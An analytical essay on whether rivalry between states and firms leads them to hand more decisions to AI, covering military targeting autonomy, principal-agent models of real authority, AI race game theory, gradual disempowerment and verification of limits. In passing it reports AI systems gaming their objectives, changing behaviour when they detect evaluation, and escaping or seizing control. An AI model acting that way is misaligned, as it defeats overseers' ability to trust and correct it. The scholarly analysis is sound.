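# Does conflict between human factions make people more or less likely to delegate power to AI?

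## What it means to delegate power to AI, and how conflict could change it

Delegating power to artificial intelligence means giving an AI system the authority to make or carry out decisions that people made before. Armies do this when software picks out targets, and banks do it when programs place trades. Much of this delegation happens among factions, meaning human groups that compete with others for power or advantage, such as states, companies, political parties, or groups within them. Factions are rivals when one's gain is at least partly another's loss. People disagree about whether rivalry leads factions to hand more or fewer decisions to AI. The answer matters for assessing the risk of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or withdraw the authority they gave.

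### One decision at four degrees of delegation

A military can delegate to AI, in varying degrees, the decision whether to strike a building that an enemy unit may be using. At the lowest degree, the AI advises. It sorts drone footage and intercepted messages and rates the building as a likely command post, and an officer works out what to do. At the second degree, the AI proposes a strike, which goes ahead only if an officer agrees. ABC17 News described a demonstration of Maven Smart System, targeting software made by the US company Palantir, in which the program identified potential targets and moved them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. At the third degree, the AI announces the strike and carries it out unless an officer vetoes it in time. At the fourth, the AI acts alone, and the officer learns of the strike afterwards.

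The easiest way to tell these apart is by what happens when the officer does nothing. If the AI only advises or proposes, the building is not attacked, but if it waits only for a veto, the attack goes ahead, even when the officer is overloaded or the enemy has jammed their radio link.

The U.S. Department of Defense's weapons directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines three categories that roughly match the upper three degrees. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive applies to weapons, so software that plans or recommends strikes fits it poorly.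 Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises this problem for AI agents that would offer commanders whole courses of action. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

The degree of delegation depends on how people use a machine as well as on what it can do. Altius drones, made by the US defence company Anduril, can execute an entire mission by themselves. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, so the drones operate at the second degree of delegation even though they are capable of more. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* similarly notes that many existing weapons meet several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on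 their operating mode. Where only doctrine limits a weapon's autonomy, a commander could order a higher degree of delegation in the middle of a war without buying anything new.

How much power each degree of delegation transfers also depends on whether anyone can undo the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats autonomy, monitoring and reversibility as separate dimensions of delegation. A person can still usefully veto a drafted email an hour later, but a veto over a missile works only if it comes in time.

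### Formal and real authority

Economists call the party that delegates a decision the principal and the party that receives it the agent. Delegation is difficult because the agent may have its own aims and may know things the principal does not. Human agents, for example, can shirk or favour their own careers. Tomašev and colleagues write that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that a system can still exploit loopholes in the objective its designers gave it, scoring well while defeating their purpose. They also cite experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour.

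*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided. In the paper's model, an agent investigates possible projects and recommends one, and the principal can always overrule the recommendation. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent learns with probability *e*. The principal picks her own favourite if she is informed, but otherwise accepts the agent's recommendation, because a project chosen blindly could turn out far worse. The agent therefore determines the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

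In the case of the officer and the targeting software, *E* in that expression is close to zero if she has no time to examine any of the targets. The software then determines the outcome in nearly every case where it proposes something. She still signs each order and keeps the right to refuse, so she has all of the formal authority but almost none of the real authority.

The model also explains why a sensible person might let this happen. The principal keeps investigating up to the point where

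(1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*).

Here *B* is the value of her best project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite project, and *g*′(*E*) is the cost of a little more checking. The left side is her gain from that extra checking. If α is 0.9, the gain is 0.55*B* when the agent is informed half the time, but only about 0.15*B* when the agent is informed 95 per cent of the time, so she will check less. These figures are only illustrative, but in general real authority passes most easily to an AI that is usually right and mostly shares its principal's aims.

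Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority towards the agent, and modern targeting involves plenty of both. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes. Individual officers may have spent longer on each target, since many people can work in parallel, but the average gives an idea of the load. The pace may rise further, as Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, reported on a tool designed to speed up targeting.

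Human approval, a rule that a person must agree before the AI's decision takes effect, protects formal authority by definition, but it does not protect real authority by itself. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is meaningful only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation; explanations and confidence scores have not reliably made people and AI perform better together. People also tend to defer to machines, a habit called automation bias, which Just Security lists among the dangers of military AI even where humans are nominally in control. Witnesses made much the same complaint to Congress in September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

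The proposed remedies differ in how much human oversight they would restore. The advocacy group ARI objects that an operator can satisfy current US policy by authorising a recommendation he has merely scanned, and it proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. That might be enough time to notice an obvious mistake on a screen, but it is hardly enough to look for a second source. A House bill of July 2026, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), goes further and would make commanders verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI. In the model, this requirement would raise *E* directly, while a delay would only make it possible for *E* to rise.

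Real authority is hard to measure from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the principal overrules the agent, and correcting for agents who stop proposing what they expect the principal to refuse. The correction seems at least as necessary with AI. If an officer has not rejected any of the targets her software proposed in a month, the software may be excellent, she may have stopped checking, or its developers may have trained it on past approvals until it learned to propose what officers approve.

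Their model also has a counterpart to the third degree of delegation, which they call contingent delegation. The agent starts without asking, and the principal can stop the work, but stopping it causes a loss. She stops it only when she expects to lose more by letting it continue. The larger the loss from stopping, the more the agent gets away with, and stopping a system in the middle of a battle or a trading day can cause a very large loss.

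One part of Aghion and Tirole's theory applies poorly to AI. They argue that a main benefit of delegating authority is that human subordinates work harder when they expect their superior to leave their proposals alone. Overruling software does not reduce its effort, so the case for delegating to AI has to rest on other benefits, such as speed, cost and quality, while the loss of control remains. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the rest of the theory to commercial AI and adds another way AI can gain real authority. A system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs can steer a decision even though managers sign it off.

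### Who receives the authority

A faction can delegate to its own AI, to a rival's AI, or to an AI that it shares with its rivals. Conflict may increase some of these kinds of delegation and reduce others. A government that fears falling behind might give its army's targeting software more freedom while removing systems built in the enemy's country from its ministries. Whether hostility appears to increase or reduce delegation would then depend on which of these changes is counted.

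The effect of conflict is harder to predict when factions share an AI. Suppose two states let one system monitor a ceasefire and decide which side has broken it. The system then has two principals who want different things. Aghion and Tirole find that conflict among principals can either reduce or increase an agent's influence. It may make a veto more likely, and it may give each principal more reason to inform herself instead of trusting the others. In more collegial arrangements, however, the agent may be able to play its principals off against each other and get its own way. Much depends on whether each state can block a ruling alone.

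Even a faction's own AI may be partly under someone else's control. Park describes stacked delegation, in which an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has already set. The buyer can change the instructions and the workflow but cannot redo the training that shaped the system's values. To isolate the effect of this training, Park compared versions of Meta's open-weight Llama model from before and after it was aligned with the developer's chosen values. The aligned version was substantially less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Suppliers and users can also disagree publicly, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in February 2026 over the use of the company's Claude model in fully autonomous weapons. If a supplier has its own stake in a conflict, the faction's AI becomes more like a rival's.

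### How much authority, and in how few hands

Total delegation is the authority that all AI systems hold together, and concentration is how much of it any one system or owner holds. One can rise while the other falls. For example, ten states at peace might each leave 10 of their 100 main decisions to the same AI, which would then make all 100 delegated decisions. If relations worsened, each state might build its own AI and, fearing the other nine, delegate 40 decisions to it. Total delegation would rise to 400 decisions, but each system would make only 40, a tenth of the total. This would alarm someone worried about human judgement disappearing from public life, but it might relieve someone worried about one machine ruling the world.

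Concentration of power also depends on who owns the AI systems. If all ten states lease their separate AIs from one company, power is less concentrated by system but no less concentrated by owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) separates two fears that are conflated in this debate: that AI concentrates power among a small group of people, and that people in general hand a great deal of power to the AI systems themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that control is always relative to somebody. One group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. For example, a government that rules through AI may lose no control even though its citizens lose a great deal.

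### The comparison that rivalry requires

AI that is cheap and good would spread without any conflict. Kulveit and colleagues list its advantages of scale separately from competitive pressure: developers can copy a system for the price of computing power, retrain it quickly and run it without rest. A public health service with no competitor would want all of that. Even in war, some of the demand for AI does not depend on the enemy's technology. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command, told Schogol that his forces often left information unexamined because they had too few analysts, a problem they would have had even against an opponent with no computers.

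The growth of military AI during a war does not by itself show that rivalry caused it. The effect of rivalry is the difference between what a faction delegates with a rival and what it would delegate without one, given the same technology. This difference can be negative. Even without a rival, a faction would not necessarily delegate everything that AI does better. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) describes a principal-agent model in which a firm may keep a decision with its staff although the AI performs better, because delegating it would weaken their incentive to develop their own judgement.

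Some reasons to delegate exist only because of a rival. The clearest is the speed premium, the advantage a side gains by deciding faster than its opponent. An air defence crew that takes a minute too long may be killed, while a tax office that takes a week over a decision instead of a minute is only slow. Rivalry can also encourage delegation indirectly. If it drives governments and companies to spend more on AI research, AI becomes better and cheaper for everyone, including organisations with no rival. Comparing organisations with and without rivals at one moment would miss that part of the effect.

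Those who believe rivalry drives delegation argue that a side that keeps a person in every decision will lose to a side that does not. They think each side knows this, so neither can safely wait. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026, "We absolutely have to stay ahead," and named targeting cycles among the things that AI improves. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, told Schogol that adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to face similar pressure. On this view, a commander or chief executive who sincerely wants people to stay in charge may still hand over one decision after another to avoid losing to someone less careful.

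Those who see rivalry as a safeguard worry more about a world without it, in which a single authority could hand all power to one AI and nobody would be strong enough to object. They would argue that rivals watch each other, publicise each other's failures and refuse to be ruled by each other's AI. An enemy also makes AI less trustworthy by trying to hack it, jam it and feed it decoys, which the U.S. Department of Defense counts among the causes of weapon failure. A commander who expects such attacks has good reason to keep people closely involved in decisions. And if one faction's AI began to gather power, the other factions would have the motive and the means to stop it, much as checks and balances are supposed to restrain an ambitious branch of government.

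## Why rivals delegate in order to keep up

Rivalry can push two factions to delegate even when both would be better off if neither did. In a simple game with invented numbers, two states compete for a prize worth 100, such as control of a disputed strait, and each decides whether to let AI run its military operations. If they make the same choice, they are equally strong and each expects 50. If only one delegates, it acts faster and wins 80 per cent of the time. Delegating also saves the delegator 5, mostly in staff. But each state that delegates adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, such as an accidental war, in which each side would lose 200.

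On average, then, each state that delegates causes both states to lose 20. If only one state delegates, it gets 80 from the prize, saves 5 and loses 20, for a total of 65. Its rival gets 20 from the prize and loses 20, for a total of 0. If both delegate, neither is faster, so each gets 50 from the prize, saves 5 and loses 40, for a total of 15. Each cell below gives State A's expected payoff and then State B's.

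| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 50, 50 | 0, 65 |
| **A delegates** | 65, 0 | 15, 15 |

Delegating is the dominant choice, meaning that it pays better whatever the rival does. Against a rival that refuses, 65 beats 50, and against a rival that delegates, 15 beats 0. So both delegate and get 15 each, when they could have had 50 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. (Adding the two chances of disaster slightly overstates the danger. If the disasters were independent, the combined chance would be 19 per cent instead of 20, and the 15 would become 17.)

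Without a rival, the same state would refuse to delegate. If it already held the strait securely, delegating would bring it only the saving of 5, against an expected loss of 20 from disaster. The technology is the same in both cases, so the state delegates only because of the rivalry.

### How much danger it takes to stop them

Suppose the disaster would reduce each state's payoff by 400 instead of 200. Each delegator now adds an expected loss of 40 for each state. If its rival refuses to delegate, a state gets 50 by refusing too and 45 by delegating. If its rival delegates, it gets −20 by refusing and −25 by delegating. Refusing is now the dominant choice, so both states keep people in charge, even though they are as hostile as before and have signed no agreement.

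Delegating raises a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points whether its rival delegates (from 20 to 50 per cent) or not (from 50 to 80 per cent). That gain is worth 30 and the saving adds 5, so a state with a rival delegates whenever the added expected disaster cost is below 35. A state without a rival gains only the saving, so it delegates only when that cost is below 5. Rivalry therefore changes the decision only when the cost is between 5 and 35. For a disaster that costs 200, this range corresponds to an added risk of 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points.

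Much depends on the speed premium, which is 30 in this game. If a lone delegator won only 55 per cent of the time, delegating would bring a gain of 5 from better odds and 5 from savings, and an expected loss of 20 from disaster would outweigh both. Rivals should therefore delegate most readily where a small advantage in speed decides who wins, and even bitter enemies have little reason to hurry if speed matters little.

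### Races with many competitors

The two states can only choose whether to delegate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which chooses how much caution to give up. The teams are building AI rather than handing decisions to it, but they face a similar tradeoff between safety and speed.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to its rivals, while a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the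 race is decided by differences in capability rather than by lower safety levels.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own victory more dangerous, at a cost of ε/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, the gain and the cost are equal. This gives

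*s* = μ/(*en*),

and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least as large as *en*.

More competitors make the race more dangerous here. With μ and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. Shared goals make the race safer. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to 60 per cent for five teams and to zero for two. Likewise, if each of the two states valued the other's victory half as much as its own, the speed premium would be worth 15 instead of 30, and the threshold for delegating would fall from 35 to 20.

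In the model, disaster becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1.5, the formulas give a 25 per cent chance of disaster when nobody knows anything, 50 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and about 52 per cent when every team knows everyone's. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay in front. This is a problem for arms control, because governments usually hope that openness will calm a race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust harder to build.

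There are exceptions. When enmity is low and cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning, a race can be safer if teams know each other's strength than if each knows only its own. If teams know only their own strength and skill matters most, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners. The model also assumes that caution always slows a team down. That seems plausible for requiring human approval in a dogfight, but less so for testing software that would otherwise fail in the field.

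### Wanting the rival to lose

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the same pressure with a rivalry coefficient, ψ. A country's security is

*U* = *m* − ψ*m*′,

where *m* is the capability of its own AI agents and *m*′ is the capability of its rival's. The economists assume that making AI safer slows the growth of its capability. A country that pauses to improve safety then loses ground to a rival that does not, so both cut safety to the lowest level they can live with. They apply the same reasoning to competing AI laboratories, and they expect competitors to deploy AI agents faster than people can check the agents' work.

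The formula supports this conclusion less than it appears to. A country's own choice of safety level does not change *m*′, so its best move is the same whether ψ is 0 or 10. The formula also contains no term for a disaster, so it gives neither side a reason to hold back. Catalini and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while harm from badly aligned AI lies in the future. That may describe how governments think, but it assumes the answer to the question that the two-state game leaves open. The parameter ψ instead measures how much of the effort is wasted. When it equals 1, two countries that advance equally end up no more secure than when they started.

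The coefficient matters more if it covers everything a rival gains or loses, including its losses in a disaster. Suppose each state in the game subtracts ψ times its rival's payoff from its own. Delegating costs the rival 30 in lost chances, plus its share of the expected disaster, and a hostile state counts part of that damage as a benefit. The highest expected disaster cost at which it still delegates becomes

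(35 + 30ψ)/(1 − ψ).

This is 35 when ψ is 0 and 100 when ψ is 0.5. The disaster with a loss of 400 was enough to stop two self-interested states, but it does not stop two states that each count half of the other's loss as their own gain. When ψ is 1, no shared disaster is bad enough to stop them. A shared danger restrains rivals only to the extent that they care more about their own losses than about coming out ahead.

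Companies can delegate recklessly even without rivals. Catalini and colleagues also show that a company will check its AI too little if other people bear most of the harm when the AI fails. A company that pays for only a tenth of the damage counts an expected cost of 40 as 4, so if delegating saves it 5, it would delegate even as a monopolist.

### Choice and selection

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI can also gain authority without anyone weighing the options, because people and organisations that resist the pressure to rely on it will eventually be displaced by those that do not. A company that keeps people in charge on principle may lose its customers to a faster competitor. Suppose companies that delegate hold a tenth of a market and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 5 per cent. Even if no manager changes her mind about delegating, the companies that delegate will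 hold more than half of the market in the seventeenth year.

Selection can also favour delegation where a sensible decision-maker would refuse. In the two-state game, a lone delegator finishes 65 ahead of its rival whether the damage from a disaster is 200, 400 or 4,000, because both sides suffer it equally. A sensible state would stop delegating once the expected damage passed 35, but selection keeps favouring delegation however large the damage is, as long as it falls on everyone. Selection works against delegation only when the damage falls mainly on the delegator, as when a company's own AI bankrupts it.

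According to Kulveit and colleagues, competition used to partly benefit people. States needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, which gave governments a reason to educate them and extend political rights. If AI can do most of that work, investing in citizens may no longer make a state stronger. Companies may also stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over, even before AI can do those jobs well. A company that later wanted to put people back in charge might struggle to find anyone with the experience.

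Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments can't be relied on to regulate companies, or voters to restrain governments, because similar incentives act on each of them separately. This outcome doesn't require anyone to plan it or any AI to seek power.

Their claim is a forecast, and selection is probably much stronger in some fields than in others. Companies often fail or change hands, but states rarely disappear, and an army that insists on human approval can survive for decades if it does not have to fight. States are more likely to copy one another out of fear, which is a choice rather than selection. Selection also acts on whole organisations, so a company with an excellent product can survive slow decisions for a long time.

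The distinction affects what could stop the process. Better information about the danger might change the minds of leaders who are choosing whether to delegate, but it would do little about selection, because a company that heeded the warning would shrink.

### A race that its winner also loses

The strongest objection to the idea that rivalry drives delegation is that a race for the most powerful AI defeats itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost all mental tasks. Like those who want the United States to race, they assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and they ask what follows from that.

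A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. Loss of control is also more likely if a lead can be decisive, because that requires the system to improve too fast for rivals to keep pace, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling it. The rival might attack the project before it is finished. Even if the project succeeded, a handful of people would have enough power to overthrow their own government.

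Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) similarly conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state might hope to put itself at the top of a new international hierarchy, but the AI might take that place instead. Racing would increase this risk by diverting time and money from safety research, encouraging secrecy, and making it harder for the two countries to work together on safety.

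In the two-state game, the objection amounts to setting the loss from a disaster at 400 or more instead of 200, which makes refusing the dominant choice. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to refuse if the other refuses but to delegate if the other delegates. The game becomes a trust dilemma if both states care more about staying independent than about dominating, so that a lone delegator's chances are worth 60 to it instead of 80. With the loss from a disaster back at 200, delegating alone yields 45, which is less than the 50 from mutual restraint. But if the rival delegates, delegating too yields 15, while holding back yields 0.

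Mutual restraint is now stable but fragile. A state loses 5 by delegating if its rival holds back and gains 15 if its rival delegates, so it should delegate once it sees more than a 25 per cent chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman argue that greater danger makes trust easier, and the same holds in this game. If each delegator adds a 12 per cent chance of disaster instead of 10, the threshold for delegating rises to 45 per cent.

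Some advocates of racing reply that a lead can make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues discuss one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to make AI safe. The race model gives this some theoretical support. In the version where every team knows the others' strength, the leader's safety level rises with its distance from the second team. But the leader has to be willing to give up some of its lead, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration, which aims for global dominance in AI, cares whether superintelligence would share human aims. The plan also works only if China takes no action to stop the leader as it falls behind.

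### Leaders who misjudge or discount the danger

Leaders may join a race even when it would be foolish, because they act on the danger they perceive. If a disaster would bring a loss of 200 and its true chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss is 40 and a leader should refuse to delegate. But if she believes the chance is 10 per cent, she will put the expected loss at 20 and delegate. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience with it.

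She may also judge the danger correctly but give it too little weight because it is distant. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, a loss of 400 ten years away counts as only about 203 today. This reduces the expected loss to about 20, well below the threshold of 35. An elected leader who expects to leave office in four years might give that loss even less weight. Fear of defeat can have a similar effect. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials who could not bear to fall behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as people who said "Better dead than Red" once considered defeat worse than nuclear war.

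The risk from errors grows with the number of competitors, because the least cautious one can decide the outcome for all. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If each leader has a 20 per cent chance of badly underestimating the danger, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does is 36 per cent with two leaders and 67 per cent with five. A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns.

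*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. The specialists ranked competitive dynamics, meaning hasty development and use of AI for advantage, among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no new precautions, and 10 per cent or less with practical precautions. These figures are estimates based on opinion, and they count a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars as a catastrophe, so they are a poor guide to the chance of losing control of AI altogether.

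Even a leader who makes no mistakes may race if she distrusts her rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it regards Chinese dominance as at least as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

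Leaders do not always race. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. So the objection gives rivals a good reason to hold back, but does not guarantee that they will.

The objection is also weaker for everyday delegation. An army that automates its targeting may cause a terrible accident, but the accident would not usually cancel everything the army had won. The objection applies best to the most advanced AI, and most of the decisions that factions hand to AI have much lower stakes.

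### Joint limits and the problem of checking them

A joint limit restricts delegation for all rivals, either by agreement or through a common authority. In the original game, a limit that kept people in charge on both sides would raise each state's payoff from 15 to 50. It would also stop selection from favoring competitors that delegate, as long as everyone obeyed it. But each state has an incentive to cheat, because secretly delegating while its rival complies would raise its payoff to 65.

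Imperfect inspections can remove this temptation. Suppose that if a state is caught cheating in time, its rival delegates too and both fall back to 15. If the chance of being caught is *q*, cheating brings 65 − 50*q* on average, which is no better than complying once *q* reaches 30 per cent. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds a similar figure, 32 per cent, in a model of an agreement to pause the development of advanced AI. At that level, a secret breakout would still succeed about two times in three, but the chance of success would no longer justify the risk.

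Being caught matters only if the other side still has time to respond. In Gan's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the same country could catch up in under six months. Shorter warning requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more money. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. It lasts almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if it costs twice as much.

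Rivals could at least look for violations of such a pause. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which a rival could observe from outside. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that outsiders would have great difficulty monitoring the work because it takes place inside commercial clouds. Both claims can be true, because a satellite can photograph a data centre without showing what its chips are computing. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

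Limits on delegation are harder to check than limits on development, because a software setting often determines whether a drone waits for permission or attacks by itself. Inspectors could count drones, as they once counted missiles, but they would not learn which setting the owner uses or would use in a war. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that inspectors would have to examine the software, and that no army wants to show an enemy targeting code that would expose its weaknesses.

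This is an acute form of a problem that Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Inspections must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without endangering its security. This balance is easiest to strike when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and separate from the rest of the armed forces, and military AI is neither. Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and hope instead for a narrower agreement about superintelligence.

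Changing a software setting also gives a rival very little time to respond. In Gan's model, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is inversely proportional to the warning time, so a day's warning would require about 365 times as much monitoring as a year's. But a rival with the same equipment could change its own settings just as quickly, so the cheat would gain little unless the first hours of fighting were decisive. This might keep a limit in place during peacetime. However, each side would have to keep its autonomous weapons ready, and both could abandon the limit at the start of a war, when the advantage of speed is greatest.

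A common authority can avoid some of these difficulties. A stock exchange, for example, can halt all trading at once without reading anyone's code, because every order passes through its systems. Two rival armies have no such authority over them, so a limit on military delegation has to depend on what each side can find out about the other.

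## Delegating in order to make a threat or promise binding

A race to keep up with a rival gives factions a reason to delegate only if AI decides faster, better or more cheaply than people. But rivalry can also make it attractive to delegate to an agent that is no more skilled than the faction itself. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by losing the ability to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, give the usual example of a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve or crash.

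An agent can serve the same purpose as the missing steering wheel. A union that wants a 5 per cent pay rise might send a negotiator who has no authority to accept less. The employer can't pressure him into a lower deal, because he couldn't sign one even if he wanted to. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for handing a decision to an agent whose instructions or goals differ from one's own, to change how a rival behaves.

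### Two owners and their managers

John Vickers (1985) and, separately, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) worked out what happens when competing companies delegate in this way. Suppose two companies sell the same product. The price is 140 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If the companies produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, the first earns

*q*₁(100 − *q*₁ − *q*₂),

which is highest when *q*₁ = (100 − *q*₂)/2. The same rule holds for the second company. When both follow it, each produces 33⅓ units, the price is about 73, and each earns about 1,111.

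The first owner would do better if he could commit to producing 50. The rival's best reply would be 25, and the owner would earn 1,250 and the rival 625. But announcing 50 would not work, because if the rival did cut its output to 25, the owner would earn most by producing 37.5. The rival therefore has no reason to believe him.

He can solve this problem by hiring a manager and paying her a bonus *b* for every unit sold, plus a share of the profit large enough that she weighs the two equally. She then behaves as if each unit cost 40 − *b*, and produces (100 + *b* − *q*₂)/2. With a bonus of 25, she wants to produce 50 when the rival produces 25. A rival that has seen her contract will therefore cut its output to 25. The owner can lower her basic salary to offset the bonus, so these profits leave out her pay. The manager is useful to the owner only because she cares about sales, since she is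 no cleverer or faster than he is.

The other owner can hire a manager too. If the bonuses are *b*₁ and *b*₂, the first company earns

(100 − *b*₁ − *b*₂)(100 + 2*b*₁ − *b*₂)/9,

and its best bonus is (100 − *b*₂)/4. That is 25 if the rival pays none. When both owners choose their best bonus, each pays 20.

| | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither owner delegates** | 33⅓ and 33⅓ | 73 | 1,111 and 1,111 |
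| **Only the first delegates** | 50 and 25 | 65 | 1,250 and 625 |
| **Both delegate** | 40 and 40 | 60 | 800 and 800 |

Both owners would be better off if neither had delegated, but neither can safely stop alone. An owner who cancelled his manager's bonus while the rival kept paying 20 would earn only 711. The two states that delegated to keep up faced the same kind of problem, although delegating doesn't make either company faster. The companies' customers benefit, since they pay 60 instead of 73.

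Strategic delegation can also make rivals compete less aggressively. Fershtman and Judd found that when companies with slightly different products compete by setting prices, each owner prefers a manager who cares less about sales than the owner does. If the rival company knows that this manager will keep the price high, it can raise its own price without losing many customers, and both companies earn more.

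### What the rival has to know

For delegation to work as a commitment, the rival must see it, believe it, and be unable to count on the principal reversing it. If the rival cannot see it, the principal does worse than if he had not delegated. For example, if the second company never learns about the bonus of 25, it goes on producing 33⅓ units. The manager produces about 46, the price falls to about 61, and her employer earns about 955 instead of the 1,111 he would have earned without her.

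The political scientist Michael Horowitz has applied this reasoning to the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade to stop Soviet ships from carrying weapons to Cuba. Horowitz imagines the blockade being enforced by autonomous ships, programmed to fire on any vessel that crossed the line. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could not have hoped that Kennedy would back down at the last moment, because Kennedy would no longer have been making the decision.

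The threat would fail if Khrushchev could not see that Kennedy had delegated the decision. Khrushchev's officers could see the ships through binoculars, but not the software. Khrushchev would have sailed on, and Kennedy would have lost the ability to hold fire. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, compare a state in this position to a driver who tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window.

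Publishing the software might not have convinced Khrushchev either, because he would have had to believe that the ships were running the published version. Kennedy would have had a strong reason to make the same announcement even if the ships were secretly waiting for a radio order from Washington.

Khrushchev might also believe the ships were autonomous but assume Kennedy could still switch them off. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that leaders generally want to keep control over whether to escalate, so this would be a reasonable guess. Khrushchev could then send a freighter towards the line and wait for Kennedy to switch the ships off.

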